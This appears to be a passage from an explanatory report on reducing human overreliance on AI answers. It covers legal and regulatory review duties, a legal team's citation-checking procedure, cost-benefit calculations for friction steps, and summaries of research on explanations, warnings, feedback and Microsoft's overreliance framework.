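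The EU AI Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. One can't just countersign the other's confirmation, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide. Some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt.

Lawyers had a duty to check their work long before chatbots existed. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the AI tool and the task. In England, the High Court ruled in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and told the profession's leaders to take practical steps to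 make sure this happens.

These duties make it easier to sanction a careless lawyer, but there is little evidence of how many mistakes they prevent. Courts kept finding invented citations after each of these statements, and better models may explain the recent decline in Charlotin's counts.

### A review procedure for a small legal team

Suppose a team of four uses AI to draft a court brief with 20 citations. The times in the table are assumptions that a real team should replace with its own.

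| Who | What they check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Associate, before using the AI | Writes down the legal question, the answer she expects and the main cases she knows, and keeps this note out of the prompt | 15 minutes |
| Paralegal | Looks up every case in a legal database and compares each quotation with the original | 1 hour |
| Second lawyer, before reading the brief | Works from a list of cases and page numbers, writes down what each court decided, then compares these notes with the brief | 3 hours 20 minutes |
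| Partner who signs | Compares the brief with the associate's note, looks for missing cases that hurt the client's position, and confirms the corrections | 45 minutes |

The paralegal should catch invented cases and false quotations. The second lawyer, who reads the opinions, should catch real cases that the brief misrepresents. The partner should catch omissions, and can use the associate's note to see whether the AI left out a case the associate already knew. Each person records their name, what they checked and what they changed. If nobody can confirm a citation, the partner removes it, even on the day of the deadline.

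The checks take 5 hours and 20 minutes in total. If the AI saved the associate 6 hours of drafting, the team gains only 40 minutes. The team could save another 2 hours by having the second lawyer read only the 8 cases the argument depends on, but it would risk misrepresenting one of the other 12. The paralegal should still look up all 20, because a single invented case can lead to a sanction.

Once a month, a lawyer from outside the team rechecks a finished brief chosen at random. The partner can also run a reliance drill, an exercise that tests whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. For example, the partner could add a false citation to an internal draft and see who finds it. The partner must record the false citation and remove it before the draft goes any further. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes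 such drills as standard practice but does not test whether they reduce overreliance.

Several signs suggest that the review has become a formality:

- The log shows that someone checked 20 opinions in 15 minutes, or filled in every entry just before the deadline.
- Reviewers report no problems for months, but the monthly recheck still finds some.
- The second lawyer's notes repeat the wording of the brief.
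- Nobody ever removes a citation or delays a filing because of a failed check.
- A planted error reaches the partner's desk with everyone's name in the log.

The partner should first find out whether the team had the five hours. If it did not, another reminder to be careful will achieve little, and the team should either move the internal deadline or use AI for fewer briefs.

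## Deciding which measures to keep

A measure that stops people accepting wrong answers often makes them reject some right ones, and it usually takes time. Whether to keep it depends on the cost of the accepted wrong answers, the rejected right answers and the time. In the running example, staff accept 80 of the week's 100 wrong answers, and each one costs $200. Suppose they also reject 45 of the 900 right answers and spend $10 of working time redoing each one.

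The company then adds a friction step: staff must enter the key figure or rule from the source before they use an answer. Accepted errors fall to 60, but wrongly rejected answers rise to 90. The step takes 30 seconds per answer, or about 8 hours and 20 minutes a week, which costs $333 at $40 an hour.

| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors, at $200 each | $16,000 | $12,000 |
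| Right answers rejected, at $10 each | $450 | $900 |
| Extra time | – | $333 |
| **Weekly cost** | **$16,450** | **$13,233** |
| Weekly cost if an accepted error costs only $20 | $2,050 | $2,433 |

The step saves $3,217 a week if an accepted error costs $200, but loses $383 if it costs $20. The break-even point is the added cost divided by the number of errors prevented:

**(45 × $10 + $333) ÷ 20 = about $39 per accepted error**

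The company should therefore use the step only for questions where a mistake costs more than that.

The result also depends on the cost of rejecting a right answer. If that cost were more than about $81 instead of $10, the step would lose money even if each accepted error cost $200. If rejecting a right answer did as much damage as accepting a wrong one, as it might with a medical diagnosis, the step would never be worthwhile, because it prevents 20 mistakes and causes 45.

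### Pooled results

The largest pooled analysis of published research does not supply reliable values for these numbers, so a company cannot use it to replace its own testing. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

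The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together usually did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people were 81% accurate at classifying bird images, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a company whose AI assistant answers tax questions more accurately than its staff may gain more by sending doubtful questions to a tax expert than by making everyone stop and think.

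Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance, but explanations may still increase overreliance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, which can leave average performance unchanged.

Little of this evidence concerns generative AI. The search ended in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and only 34 of the 370 results came from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. On those tasks, people working with AI did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.19), but the difference could be due to chance.

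In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical experiment had about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. Only 10 papers included feedback on the right answers.

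When people got both AI explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). When they got explanations without feedback, the combination did worse (g = −0.31). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

This is a good reason to test feedback, but only weak evidence that it works. None of the experiments compared people with and without feedback, so the experiments that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. The favourable result rests on 24 measurements from at most ten papers, and its 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Immediate feedback is hard to provide in daily work, although a company can offer it in training by using old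 questions with known answers.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments without pooling their results. It concludes that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate, and that getting users to check for themselves is more promising. In one experiment it describes, 93 people chose between job candidates with help from an AI. Telling them that the AI could make mistakes led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more made better decisions. Stressing that participants were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on checking.

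Romeo and Conti infer from one small recent experiment and an earlier review that accountability lacks support as a remedy for automation bias. That is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. The flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which was too old for Romeo and Conti to include, found that some kinds of accountability did help.

The review's total of 19,774 participants also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because 9,000 of them took part in a single experiment on identifying aircraft. Romeo and Conti don't identify any of the systems they list as a language model. They excluded conference papers, where much of the research on people and language models appears, including the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

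The meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues deals entirely with language models, but it includes only ten studies of clinicians, and its averages for accuracy, scores and time each come from two or three of them. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to make a correct diagnosis or interpretation, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect. They took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with an interval from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower. The analysis also compares clinicians with and without a model, so it can't help a hospital choose between safeguards such as a warning and a second reviewer.

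Raees and Papangelis come closer to a ranking by sorting measures by their effect on appropriate reliance. They list friction and second opinions as helpful. They found no effect for displays of the AI's uncertainty, or for explanations based on examples or on features of the case. The harmful group includes task difficulty, which is a condition of the work and not something a designer would add to help users. However, each entry rests on only a few experiments, and seven of the 22 experiments in the review used a simulated AI.

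### Three measures on the same questions

Testing measures against each other on the same tasks avoids having to compare results from different tasks. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a standing warning, highlighted words and an "implicit answer", with about 100 people per version. In the implicit version of the law school questions, GPT-4o argued for an option without naming it, so readers had to work out which option the argument supported.

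The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. The last column estimates their overall accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming they behave as they did in the experiment and again get 36% of the questions right on their own.

| Version | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Estimated accuracy with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
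| Ordinary advice | 56% | 66% | 72% |
| Standing warning | 44% | 71% | 75% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 52% | 65% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 58% | 68% |

Highlighting and the implicit answer did the most to stop people following wrong advice, but with a good assistant they would probably make people less accurate. These estimates are rough, because each person answered only two of these questions and the differences in following right advice could be due to chance. In the experiment, where half the advice was wrong, none of the measures significantly changed accuracy.

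The trade-off was clearer in the bean-counting task, where the implicit version left out the last step of GPT-4o's calculation. If any move towards the AI's figure counts as following its advice, the implicit version significantly reduced the share of unhelpful advice that people followed, from 85% to 57%, and the share of helpful advice, from 91% to 67%. It also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the time they spent on their first estimate. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people ignored the advice because finishing the sum didn't seem worth the effort.

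People's confidence is a poor guide to which measure works. Across all four versions of the law school task, confidence rose more when people made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one.

The whole experiment concerns generative AI, but its conditions differed from office work. The warning told people to verify the advice, but the researchers asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only reread the advice and think again. In an office, the same warning might do more because staff can look things up, or less because they see it every day.

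### The measures side by side

The next table summarizes the evidence on each measure. "Moderate" means several experiments mostly agree, "mixed" means they conflict, and "weak" means only one or two small or indirect studies exist. No measure has strong evidence from ordinary work with generative AI.

| Measure | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
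| Model's explanation of its answer | Usually more | Usually more | A little reading time | Moderate |
| Sources or passages next to the answer | Usually fewer | Usually the same or more | Reading time, if people read them | Moderate |
| Critiques of the answer | Probably fewer | Unclear, since critiques can be false | Time to check each objection | Weak |
| Standing warning | Slightly fewer, or no change | Little change | Almost none | Mixed |
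| Hedged wording | Fewer | Fewer | Users like the tool less | Weak |
| Confidence scores and highlighting | Fewer, the same or more | Fewer, the same or more | Some extra time, and work to test the signal | Mixed |
| Friction before accepting an answer | Usually fewer | Probably fewer | Time and annoyance | Moderate for older systems, weak for chatbots |
| Fuller approval requests for agents | Fewer unsafe actions approved | Slightly fewer safe actions approved | About 17 seconds per request | Weak |
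| Reading about AI's limits | Little clear change | Possibly fewer | Minutes per person | Weak |
| Practice at judging AI answers | Probably fewer | Unclear | Hours per person | Weak |
| Feedback on outcomes | Unclear | Unclear, though overall accuracy may rise | Someone has to establish the right answer | Weak |
| Review by a second person | Fewer, if the reviewer has time and the sources | Possibly fewer | Minutes or hours per item | Weak |

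When staff can check answers against a document, the best measure to try first is showing them the relevant passage. This takes little effort and doesn't seem to make people reject many more correct answers. A standing warning takes so little effort that even a small benefit would justify it, but it isn't a reliable way to prevent serious mistakes. Friction, fuller approval requests and second reviewers make more sense where a single error would do serious harm.

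Two measures may work less well together than their separate effects suggest. When Kim and colleagues showed people both explanations and sources, the explanations cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. A company that plans to use several measures should test them together.

### Microsoft's framework

Before testing anything, a product team has to work out where overreliance is likely and what might reduce it. Microsoft's *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, March 2025) guides teams through this with a set of questions about risk, followed by three design goals. It is for products whose answers draw on a reliable source, such as a company database or web search results, so it suits the staff assistant better than a brainstorming tool.

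The questions cover three subjects:

- **Mistakes.** What kinds of mistake can the AI make, how often, and how hard are they to spot? Rare mistakes may be harder to notice.
- **Consequences.** What happens if a user accepts a mistake, and how much does this vary between uses?
- **Users.** Which users know little about AI or the subject, are new to the task, or trust AI a great deal?

These subjects roughly match the error rate, the cost per error and the accepted-error rate in the loss formula. Microsoft also suggests imagining a headline that overreliance on the product could cause, such as one about a company losing millions because of faulty AI-generated data.

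The team then works on the three design goals. To give users a realistic idea of what the AI can do and where it fails, Microsoft suggests disclaimers and introductions for new users. To signal when users should check the AI's output, it suggests highlighting, confirmation dialogues and critiques. To make checking easier, the team can provide sources and explanations that are easy to find, and test whether they help.

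Vorvoreanu and colleagues derived the goals from obstacles to appropriate reliance they had seen in multiple studies. For example, Microsoft's *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a talk on the company's internal research, reports that even advanced users of generative AI mostly lack a useful understanding of how it works. The goals also fit the account in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, since users need to know both that an answer may be wrong and how to find out easily.

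The evidence for the problems is better than the evidence for the solutions. The experiments Microsoft cites tested individual measures, so they can't show whether following the framework leads to products whose users accept fewer mistakes. Microsoft's 2024 review lists critiques among the measures that reduce overreliance, but people in the OpenAI experiment on critiques were already assigned to look for flaws. Microsoft warns that many measures can backfire and recommends testing them on users.

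Its list of metrics includes accuracy, time and satisfaction, but no separate question about correct answers that users reject. It also gives no rule for deciding when a measure costs more than it saves. A team can fill both gaps with the calculation at the start of this section.

### Testing a measure

The company should test the friction step on real questions from its staff, by randomly giving it to half of them and comparing the two groups. Suppose each group sees 100 wrong answers, and the group without the step accepts 80 while the group with it accepts 60. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 8 to 32 percentage points. If the other costs stay as estimated, the step would save between about $700 and $5,700 a week. That range is too wide for a precise budget, but it justifies keeping the step.

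The report on the test should give accepted errors, wrongly rejected answers and time separately. Counting only accepted errors would make the step look profitable even at $20 per error, where it would appear to save $400 but actually loses $383. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those cases, so rejecting advice is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

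A step that saves money on average can also waste some groups' time. Suppose the tax team asks 200 of the 1,000 questions and accounts for 18 of the 20 errors that the step prevents. If the extra rejections and time are spread evenly over all questions, the step saves the tax team $3,443 a week and costs everyone else $227. The company would do better to use the step only for the tax team. Before the test, it should decide which groups to compare, because if it looks at enough groups afterwards, one will seem to benefit by chance.

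The company should repeat the test after staff have had some weeks of normal use to get used to the step. At $200 per error, the step has to prevent about four accepted errors a week to cover its costs. It may prevent fewer if staff learn to copy the figure from the assistant's answer without opening the source. The extra rejections may also disappear, but the step will still take 30 seconds per answer, and it would have to prevent two errors a week to cover the cost of that time alone.

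A new model calls for another test because the benefit of the step depends on the error rate. If staff accept and reject the same proportions of answers as before, the weekly result changes as follows:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Accepted errors prevented | Net effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | Saves $3,217 |
| 5% | 10 | Saves $1,192 |
| 1% | 2 | Loses $428 |

The step stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 2%. But a new model reaching that level isn't enough reason to drop it, because the remaining errors may cost more than $200 each, and staff who have come to trust the model may accept a larger share of them.
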